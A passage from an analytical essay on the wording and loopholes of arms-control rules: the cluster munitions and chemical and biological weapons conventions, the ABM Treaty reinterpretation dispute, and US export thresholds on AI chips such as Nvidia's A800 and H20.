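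The United States and Israel can still make and buy the XM1208 because neither has joined the convention. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites media reports that the Pentagon agreed to buy at least $210 million worth from an Israeli state-owned company. The convention had earlier affected the shell indirectly. The Intercept (2026) reports that Elbit, a private Israeli company, cancelled production after a backlash from investors in signatory countries. The state-owned company Tomer, which did not face that pressure, then revived the shell.

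### Fighting alongside states outside the treaty

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions promise never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it forbids. But many members are allies of the United States, which has not joined, and expect to fight alongside it. Article 21 therefore lets members take part in military operations with states outside the convention that "might engage in activities prohibited" to members.

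Article 21 does not allow members to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions themselves. It also does not allow them to "expressly request" the use of cluster munitions when they have "exclusive control" over the choice of munitions.

A Canadian officer might call for artillery support from an American battery during a joint operation. If she asks only for help and the Americans choose cluster shells, Article 21 protects her. If she asks for cluster shells by name but the American commander could have refused, the limit on express requests arguably doesn't apply either, because the choice was not exclusively hers. This would probably surprise a reader of the treaty's promise never to encourage anyone to use cluster munitions.

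Section 11 of Canada's act adopts that reading. It lets Canadian personnel in joint operations expressly request cluster munitions when the Canadian forces do not have exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Other members could object that such a request is the encouragement that Article 1 forbids, and that Article 21 requires members to make their "best efforts to discourage" outside states from using the weapons.

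The case for some protection is strong. Without it, a Canadian medic or radio operator might risk prosecution because an ally fired a shell she didn't choose, and several NATO members might have stayed out of the treaty. But the word "exclusive" mainly protects people who ask for the weapon, since the medic would be just as safe if the text forbade every express request.

### Is the exclusion a loophole?

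The five criteria are better justified. The convention says that a munition must meet them "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", the two harms that led governments to ban cluster munitions. An older American artillery shell scatters 88 bomblets. If 5 per cent fail, four or five are left on the ground. BONUS has two warheads, so it could leave at most two even if both failed. A ban that covered BONUS might also lead armies to fire many ordinary shells at the same tank, putting anyone nearby in more danger.

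Critics can reply that the criteria suited governments that already owned such shells. The convention sets no maximum failure rate and requires no independent tests. A sensor that finds a vehicle may not be able to distinguish soldiers from a family inside it, and self-destruction mechanisms can fail. If a shell with all five features proved dangerous in practice, the words about avoiding indiscriminate effects might serve as a further condition, but a government could also read them as only explaining the list. Canada's act, published by Justice Canada, lists the features but omits those words, so a Canadian court would have less text to support the stricter reading.

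On balance, the exclusion seems justified, because the features make both kinds of harm less likely. Much of the continuing harm comes from states that never joined the convention. A report covered in Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counted at least 1,063 casualties in 2025. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar and Syria have all reportedly used cluster munitions recently, and none is a party. If battlefield evidence against BONUS emerged, two thirds of the parties voting at an amendment conference could adopt a tighter list, though it would bind only the states that accepted it. That is still easier than changing Protocol III, which requires consensus.

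### A maker's purpose and a weapon's effects

When a ban depends on a weapon's purpose, much of the evidence comes from the people the ban restricts. The manufacturer writes the specification and the army writes the manual, and both can describe a shell as a smoke munition before anyone fires it. Even if that description is honest, readers can learn little from it about what happens when the shell's burning contents land on a roof. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some of this difficulty with a general purpose criterion, which covers every toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. The criterion doesn't cover white phosphorus smoke shells, because armies use them for smoke and fire, not for their toxicity.

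Most of the cluster munition criteria are easier to check. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh them and look for a self-destruction mechanism. But these features are substitutes for measured effects and can mislead. Israel's M85 bomblet had a self-destruction mechanism and a claimed failure rate of about 1 per cent, but a study of strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war put the real rate nearer 10 per cent. The M85 would fail the convention's test on weight and targeting, so the convention's longer list of criteria gave better protection than a rule requiring only self-destruction would have.

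A rule based on effects would need someone to measure them under realistic conditions. For incendiary weapons, governments could forbid firing any munition over a populated area if it scatters burning material over an area more than, say, 50 metres across. They would argue about the distance limit and what counts as populated. But the rule would cover a white phosphorus shell that spreads burning wedges over 125 metres, whatever its maker designed it to do. Investigators could gather evidence of a breach from photographs and scorched roofs.

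## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole category of weapons, regardless of whether a substance is on a list or what a manufacturer designed a shell to do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the chemical industries of the convention's 193 parties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an equally broad ban but no inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much wording can achieve without inspections.

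### The general purpose criterion

Most usage restrictions name a forbidden act and allow everything else. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This definition is called the general purpose criterion. A chemical is toxic if its action on living things can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

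Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and a waterworks may keep ten tonnes of it to disinfect a city's water, but it is a chemical weapon if an air force drops cylinders of it on a town. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had done this at Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

The word "intended" weakens the chemical convention less than "intentionally" weakens Section 702 or OpenAI's contract. An agency breaks Section 702's limit only if it meant to target an American, so doubtful cases fall outside the ban. The chemical convention covers doubtful cases because it treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The amount must also fit that purpose, which an inspector can check without knowing what any official was thinking. A few grams of nerve agent would be plausible for testing gas masks,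 for example, but five tonnes would not.

### Novichok and the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what a company must declare and which of its plants inspectors may visit. They do not define the ban, though readers sometimes mistake them for it. Article II describes the listed chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures". Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals that factories produce in bulk.

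Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, and the negotiators left them off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. In March 2018 someone put one of them on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

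If the convention had banned only the chemicals on its schedules, Russia could have argued that the substance was legal, no matter who had used it. The general purpose criterion ruled out that defence, because poisoning a man at his front door is not a permitted purpose.

In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. About ten weeks later, in August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that the nerve agent in his blood and urine resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. The schedules were already out of date again, but the ban still covered the poison.

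Because the schedules omitted Novichok, the rules on declaring and inspecting Schedule 1 chemicals didn't apply to it until 2020. Inspectors still need lists, because a factory manager has to know which products to report and can't realistically assess whether each solvent in the building could incapacitate someone. The drafters therefore used a broad standard for the ban and precise rules for inspection. A weapon missing from the inspection rules is harder to find, but it is still illegal under the ban.

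### The law enforcement exception

The convention is weaker on police use. The last permitted purpose in Article II is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Governments were unwilling to give up tear gas, and some also execute prisoners with lethal drugs. But the convention doesn't define law enforcement, and "including" suggests that the term covers more than riot control. The convention defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends, but it doesn't clearly limit the police to those agents.

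The exception is not supposed to cover warfare. In Article I(5), as published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, each party promises "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare", but the convention doesn't define "method of warfare" either. When the United States ratified the convention in 1997, it kept a 1975 executive order allowing its forces to use tear gas in some defensive operations, such as rescuing a pilot shot down behind enemy lines. US officers can argue that using tear gas saves lives, since they might otherwise have to shoot. Another government could reply that a rescue in enemy territory is part of the war.

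The "types and quantities" test applies to the police too, but nobody has set the quantities. Crowley and Dando (2025), in *Development and use of riot control agents*, want the OPCW's scientific advisers to set them, and also warn about large sprayers, multi-barrel launchers and drones that can spread tear gas over wide areas. A police force could buy such a drone to clear a square, and an army could fly the same model over a trench. The advisers warned in 2023 that this equipment "increasingly resemble[d] military equipment".

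### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, over 40 armed Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Eighteen suicide bombers sat among the hostages. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system early on 26 October. They then stormed the building and shot most of the bombers while they were unconscious.

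More than 730 hostages survived. By the end of the year, investigators had counted 129 dead, 125 of whom did not die of bullet wounds. *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, a scientific review, puts the toll at 130 and attributes 125 of those deaths to the gas. The figures differ mainly because Russian authorities counted in different ways and hospitals kept incomplete records. Officials had asked hospitals to prepare for gunshot and blast wounds, and the victims' relatives said nobody had told the medical staff what the gas was.

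The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, but held that Russia had violated the right to life through its poor planning of the rescue and its inadequate investigation. It did not rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Four days after the raid, Russia's health minister said that the gas contained derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. According to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, Russian authorities argued that the convention did not prohibit these compounds because they were not lethal. That argument fails because the convention's definition of a toxic chemical includes those that cause "temporary incapacitation".

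The law enforcement exception gave Russia a much better argument. Its forces were freeing hostages on its own territory, which is law enforcement in any ordinary sense, and the bombers might have killed everyone in the building. A critic could answer that a gas that kills roughly one in eight hostages isn't of a type consistent with rescuing them. The convention's wording supports both positions, and few governments challenged Russia at the time.

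### The 2021 decision on aerosols

The parties took nineteen years to settle the main question the siege had raised. Fentanyl is one of many chemicals that act on the central nervous system (CNS). The OPCW's scientific advisers don't regard these chemicals as riot control agents, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation and because drugs that are safe under medical supervision can easily kill as an aerosol (OPCW, 2021). Nobody controls how much of an aerosol each person in a theatre inhales.

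On 1 December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10 to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, under which such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A police force that pumped fentanyl into a theatre, even to save lives, could no longer rely on the law enforcement exception.

The decision covers only aerosols, so police could still argue that the exemption permits a tranquillizer dart. The US State Department therefore went too far when it said, in a statement reported by the Lokmat Times, that the vote had effectively ended the exemption. The decision also does not define "CNS-acting chemicals" or list any, and Crowley and Dando want the OPCW to provide guidance that does both.

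Russia objected to the procedure as well as the content. When the OPCW's Executive Council endorsed the text in March 2021, the Russian ambassador argued that it circumvented Article XV, which requires consensus for amendments (Shulgin (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). His objection has some merit, since ten votes against the decision make it hard to call it an interpretation all the parties share. But the convention lets its members decide questions of substance by a two-thirds majority when they can't reach consensus, and this decision interpreted an undefined phrase without changing it. The voting rule largely explains why the OPCW could narrow its loophole, whereas under the CCW's consensus rule Russia could block even a discussion of white phosphorus.

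### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine says Russian forces have used riot control agents and other toxic chemicals on the front line more than 14,000 times since 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Tear gas rarely kills outdoors, but it can make other weapons deadlier. The story cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops used it to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shot them, much as US troops used white phosphorus in Fallujah.

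For two years outsiders could confirm little of this. In May 2024 the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", the Kyiv Independent reported. On 20 September 2024, border guards near the Ukrainian village of Illinka heard a drone and something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look noticed a pungent smell, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade from the trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024).

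The OPCW later confirmed CS in samples from other incidents. Its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) covers one near Mariivka in February 2025, where border guards found two grenades beside a burned drone. Laboratories detected CS in the grenades and traces of it on the drone's frame.

None of these reports identified who was responsible. The OPCW's staff explained that their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Russia considered even this work excessive, arguing that technical assistance did not include interviewing witnesses or investigating (TASS).

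In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack, which the OPCW had assisted. It was the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence included a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). The OPCW found that Ukraine had handled the evidence to OPCW standards but did not itself attribute the attack (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). Ukrainian prosecutors have also named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, whom they suspect of ordering at least seven such attacks.

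Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. It does not defend dropping tear gas into a trench as law enforcement, so if Ukraine's account is right, Russia has breached Article I(5) rather than exploited a loophole in its wording. The law enforcement exception still makes a breach harder to prove. It allows Russia to own tear gas grenades for its police, so finding a warehouse full of them would prove little. Investigators have to show who dropped a particular grenade on a particular trench.

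On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop, and asked the OPCW to use its own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators. A year earlier, Crowley and Dando had urged the parties to send a fact-finding mission and a team to establish who was responsible. The convention also lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

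### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The biological convention's ban is, if anything, stricter. In Article I, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins if their type or quantity has "no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. A justification must exist, whatever the holder claims to intend, and there is no exception for law enforcement. The treaty has 189 parties, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA).

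The Soviet Union helped to negotiate this text and ratified it in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed biological weapons. The wider Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

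Article I prohibited this programme under any reading, but the Soviet government did not need a loophole, because nobody had the right to inspect its plants. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The ban didn't stop the work, although it forced the programme into hiding and meant that Yeltsin was admitting to a violation.

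The permitted purposes also leave some room for argument. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how it would perform. Officials called the work defensive, which is plausible, but Article I also bans weapons "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and government lawyers reportedly disagreed about whether the copy was such a weapon. The convention has no inspectors, so other countries learned of the project from the newspaper's report.

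That same year the United States rejected a draft inspection system after more than six years of talks. It argued that inspections would miss cheating while exposing companies' secrets and its own defensive research. The first objection is serious, because a vaccine plant's fermenters can also grow anthrax, and a government could destroy a culture before inspectors arrived and regrow it from a small sample. The quantity of material a country holds is therefore much weaker evidence in biology than in chemistry.

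Inspection has worked better for chemical weapons. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. But it had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the attack in Salisbury. Inspectors can count shells in a declared depot far more easily than they can find an undeclared perfume bottle of nerve agent.

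### General-purpose software

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) use the history of earlier weapons bans to assess possible limits on AI. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but governments might agree to limit particular uses. Verification would be difficult because a government could change a weapon's software after an inspection.

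Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difficulty more generally. When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely to detect cheating. But if the technology is also built into much of a country's economy and armed forces, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the ban, so governments refuse it. General-purpose software creates both problems. Scharre and Lamberth therefore consider limits on things that are easier to inspect, including the physical features of weapons and the computing hardware that AI needs.

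## The reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In October 1985 the US government announced that the unchanged text of its 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union allowed tests that American officials had until then treated as forbidden. The dispute lasted until 1993, and much of it concerned the treaty's use of the word "currently".

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would probably build more of them to get through. The treaty therefore banned nationwide defences. It allowed each side up to 100 interceptor missiles around its capital and another 100 around one field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site.

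In 1972, missile defences consisted of ground-launched rockets and the radars that guided them. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence of the whole country, and in the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", researchers studied lasers and other weapons in space. This raised the question of whether the treaty covered weapons that nobody could build when the negotiators wrote it.

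### Three provisions and two readings

The answer depends on how two articles of the treaty relate to Agreed Statement D. That statement appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), and the heads of the two delegations initialled it on the day their governments signed the treaty.

| Provision | Wording | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
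|---|---|---|---|
| Article II | An ABM system is "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars | Anything that does this job is an ABM system, and the three parts are the examples that existed in 1972 | Only a system made of those three parts is an ABM system |
| Article V(1) | Neither side may "develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are at sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land | Nobody may test an anti-missile laser in space | Nobody may test interceptor missiles, launchers or radars in space |
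| Agreed Statement D | If systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and agreement | A side may test new technology at fixed sites on land, but needs an amendment to deploy it | A side may test new technology anywhere, but needs an agreement to deploy it |

Suppose that in 1987 the United States had put a laser on a satellite and used it to destroy a long-range missile in flight. Under the narrow reading, this would have broken Article V(1), which bans testing space-based ABM systems. Under the broad reading, the laser would not have counted as an ABM system, so the ban would not have applied, and the United States could have continued the tests as long as it did not deploy the lasers as a working defence.

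### Sofaer's case for the broad reading

The broad reading began outside the State Department. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) appeared in April, and a Defense Department lawyer then argued that the United States could even deploy the new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge and the State Department's legal adviser, studied the question and took a middle position. He thought the treaty barred deployment but allowed development and testing.

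His best textual argument was that the narrow reading makes Statement D redundant. Article III lets each side deploy only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If "ABM systems" included lasers, Article III would already forbid deploying them, and the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement.

The Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found another clue in Article V(2). It bans launchers that reload rapidly but doesn't limit lasers, which can fire continuously without reloading. This suggests that the drafters of Article V were thinking only about rockets. McConnell (1987) placed the staff's finding in the Congressional Record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*.

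Sofaer also relied on the history of the talks. In the Miller Center's *Abraham D. Sofaer Oral History*, he recalls that the American delegation had instructions to get the narrow reading stated explicitly and proposed wording that would have made it "absolutely clear". The Soviet delegation repeatedly refused limits on unknown devices. According to the Republican staff, the Soviets agreed to the phrase "currently consisting of" only after the Americans promised to deal with future systems outside Article II. The final text does not contain the explicit ban the Americans had wanted. A party that asks for a clause and fails to get it cannot easily claim later that a vaguer clause means the same thing. If Sofaer was right about the talks, the United States was also obeying a limit that the Soviet Union had never accepted.

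### The negotiators' reply

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and seven of his colleagues rejected the broad reading in a public letter in March 1987. Paul Nitze was the only senior negotiator who supported the broad reading. He had worked on the question with Sofaer, and had defended the narrow reading in a speech as late as May 1985.

The word "currently" is the main difficulty for Sofaer. If the negotiators had meant to define an ABM system as only those three parts, they could have written "consisting of" without it. In a letter explaining the treaty to President Nixon, which he passed to the Senate, the State Department (1972) wrote that Article II defined an ABM system "in terms of its function".

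The negotiators also had an explanation for Statement D. Its opening words tie it to Article III, which concerns deployment at fixed sites on land. In 1971 the United States had a secret programme to develop ground-based lasers and wanted to keep testing them. The narrow reading allows such tests, so the phrase "created in the future" makes sense without allowing anything in space. The two delegations had also settled Statement D before they finished Article III, so it was not redundant when written. It also added a test for which new devices count, since it applies to components "capable of substituting for" an interceptor, a launcher or a radar, and a device that merely assisted a radar would not qualify.

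Smith and Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, also pointed out that Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems" and "components", which Article V(1) bans from space. Under the broad reading, these terms would have to mean one thing in the treaty and another in a statement that the same delegations had agreed to.

The broad reading would also have defeated much of the treaty's purpose. The treaty limited each side to fifteen launchers at its test ranges, but that limit would not have covered lasers, which need no launcher. A government could have put a hundred lasers into orbit, said they were all for testing, and come close to the nationwide defence that Article I forbade.

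The narrow reading had its own weaknesses. Nunn conceded that Sofaer had found "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. The passage on future systems in the State Department's 1972 letter rules out deploying them but doesn't mention testing. To find the ban on tests in space, a senator would have had to combine the definition by function with the separate passage on Article V.

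Practice favoured the narrow reading, though this was disputed. The eight negotiators wrote that Soviet statements and actions had been consistent with it for fourteen years. The Republican staff replied that the Soviet Union had always allowed itself such tests and had turned to the narrow reading only in March 1985, to stop SDI. On balance, the narrow reading is clearly better, mainly because the broad one can't explain "currently" or the repeated use of "ABM systems". But the United States had wanted an explicit ban and ended up having to rely on the word "currently".

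### Wording for technology that does not exist yet

Article V could have prevented most of this argument with one more sentence, such as "This ban applies to any system with the function described in Article II, whatever technology it uses." The treaty has no such sentence partly because of Soviet resistance and partly because of secrecy. The American negotiators had orders not to discuss which new technologies might work against missiles, because that could have revealed what the United States was working on. They could hardly propose a clause about lasers, so the two sides wrote about "other physical principles" instead.

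Even a clear definition by function would have left some questions open. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 1987 that "component" and "develop" lacked adequate definitions under the narrow reading too. For example, a telescope on a satellite would be a component if it did the whole job of a radar, but not if it only helped an interceptor find a warhead. The federation proposed applying the limits on testing and deployment to devices whose capability exceeded set technical thresholds.

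Ordinary rockets caused a similar problem. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not those against shorter-range ones, and it did not draw a precise line between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how the United States later had to negotiate one with Russia. By then the Americans wanted room for advanced defences against shorter-range missiles, and the Russians wanted to limit what those defences could do. Agreement might have been easier in 1972, when neither side had such weapons to protect, but the negotiators would have had to guess which capabilities would matter.

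### Who could interpret the treaty, and from what record

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced the broad reading in a television interview on 6 October 1985, before the administration had consulted Congress, its allies or the Soviet Union. Sofaer still thinks his reading was right, but he calls the announcement "a major blunder". The Soviet Union called the new reading "a deliberate deceit". Within days George Shultz, the Secretary of State, said that the broad reading was fully justified but that SDI tests would keep to the narrow one for the time being.

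The treaty gave no court the power to decide between the readings. It set up a joint commission to consider ambiguous situations, but the commission could not impose an answer on either government. In practice the main check on the administration was the Senate, which had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

Senators had trouble judging Sofaer's historical argument because the negotiating record was secret. Frye (1986), in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*, writes that it took them many months to get the administration to hand over the documents. Sofaer says he argued for releasing the record to the senators. He also complains that some of them declared what the treaty meant after seven minutes in the room where the papers were kept.

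Sofaer's case was much weaker on the record of the Senate's 1972 deliberations, which was mostly public. A memo by one of his assistants had found no evidence that officials had presented the narrow reading to the Senate, but it omitted statements suggesting they had. Sofaer gave the memo to a House committee, then discovered the omissions and wrote to Nunn that it was inadequate. Nunn refuted the memo on the Senate floor in March 1987 and only afterwards put Sofaer's letter into the record.

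The argument then moved to whether a president has to follow what officials told the Senate. Critics used the name "Sofaer doctrine" for the view that a president has wide latitude to depart from that testimony. Sofaer describes a more modest position, accepting that the executive can't abandon a meaning it clearly presented to the Senate. He argues, however, that a treaty is the agreement between its parties, so American testimony did not bind the Soviet Union, which had no part in it. He is right about the Soviet Union, but if a president can find a new meaning in secret papers, senators can't know what they are voting for.

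The administration's new, broad reading of the ABM Treaty was public, and the Soviet Union and the Senate each had reasons to defend the narrow reading. Both objected before the administration had carried out any test that depended on the broad reading. The government's new reading of Section 215, which it kept secret, lasted nine years.

### The Senate's condition, the return to the narrow reading and the exit clause

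Congress first used its control over funding to keep SDI tests within the narrow reading, through a provision it passed in late 1987 and renewed in later years. Reagan had objected to an earlier version in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), arguing that a broader interpretation would "save time and money". The Federation of American Scientists noted that his administration had considerable difficulty explaining which additional tests it would run.

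The dispute also affected the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries gave up a whole class of missiles. Nunn warned that he would not support the INF Treaty unless the administration retreated on the ABM Treaty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. The Senate demanded the entire INF negotiating record, which was so large that probably no senator reviewed it, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). One senator argued in The New York Review of Books that using the secret ABM record had "resolved nothing", and that the INF Treaty would fail unless his colleagues agreed not to rely on such records.

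When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988, it attached a condition that the United States must interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. A president who wants to adopt a different interpretation needs Congress to agree. This gives officials' explanations to the Senate much more weight than papers the senators never saw. However, the condition restrains only the American side, and it did not settle the meaning of the ABM Treaty.

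The first Bush administration continued to endorse the broad reading. Until September 1989 the Soviet Union refused to sign a treaty reducing long-range missiles unless the two sides first agreed on what the ABM Treaty meant. The reinterpretation had therefore held up arms reductions for almost four years without producing any extra tests. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct.

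The Reagan administration had more open ways to escape the treaty's limits than reinterpreting them. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. The Republican staff argued that Soviet violations entitled the United States to suspend or terminate the treaty. Under Article XV, either side could also withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests" and told the other side what those events were.

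An exit clause like this does little to restrain a determined government, because the government decides whether the events are extraordinary. But it has to leave openly, accept the political consequences and give the other side time to respond. It also frees the other side from its obligations, whereas the Reagan administration had hoped to keep the treaty's limits on Soviet rockets while testing its own lasers. Even some opponents of the treaty preferred withdrawal. The Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* argued that withdrawing under Article XV was the proper way to remove the treaty's limits, and that bypassing them would set a bad precedent.

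President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence and eventually chose to withdraw from the treaty. The National Security Archive noted at the time that his administration postponed some tests in autumn 2001 while it sought Russian cooperation after the September 11 attacks. Bush gave notice on 13 December, and the treaty ended six months later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) argues that the treaty had contributed to stability and made deeper cuts in nuclear arsenals possible. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but the treaty gave the United States the right to withdraw.

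## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets measurable limits called technical thresholds, and an exporter needs a licence to send China a chip that reaches them. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed thresholds in 1987 to settle which devices the ABM Treaty limited. Because a threshold is precise, a manufacturer can work out exactly how powerful a chip it may sell without a licence.

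### The 2022 limits and the A800

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with slow connections spend more time waiting.

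The A100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, reached both limits. Nvidia's data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. NVLink, the chip's connection to other chips, runs at 600 GB/s.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing performance as the A100, but its NVLink ran at 400 GB/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. Adding the 64 GB/s of the chip's ordinary connection to its server brought the total to 464 GB/s, still below the limit. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so lowering one figure was enough to make the A800 legal to sell without a licence. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, the A100's more powerful successor.

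BIS wrote the 2022 rule to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so Nvidia couldn't slow the connection with a software setting that a customer could reverse. BIS had a reason to require both limits, since a limit on transfer rate alone would have covered chips that only route data around a network, and a limit on performance alone risked covering graphics cards for video games.

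### The 2023 formula and the H20

A year later, BIS had learned that chips the rule didn't cover could be nearly as good as controlled chips for training AI models. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on transfer rate and introduced two new measures.

Total processing performance is essentially the old calculation with clearer instructions. BIS clarified them because companies had pointed out several ways to count operations. For example, the rule counts a chip's ordinary speed, but data sheets often advertise the speed it reaches only by skipping zeros, which is usually twice as high.

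Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its die, the piece of silicon that does the processing. BIS added it so that buyers couldn't replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such substitutions "chiplet workarounds".

The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, according to Nvidia, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9.

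| Test in the 2023 rule | A100 (performance 4,992, density 6.04) | H20 (performance 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier: performance of at least 4,800 | Meets it | Far below |
| Upper tier: performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Meets it | Density too low |
| Lower tier: performance from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Already in the upper tier | Performance too low by 32 |
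| Lower tier: performance of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Already in the upper tier | Density too low by about 0.3 |

If the H20 performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148 trillion, its processing performance would be exactly 2,400 and the rule would cover it. Its low performance density depends on its large die. The H20 uses the same die design as Nvidia's H200 but has only about 15 per cent of the H200's processing performance. The formula counts the area of the whole die, so silicon that adds nothing to the chip's speed still lowers its density and helps to keep it outside the rule.

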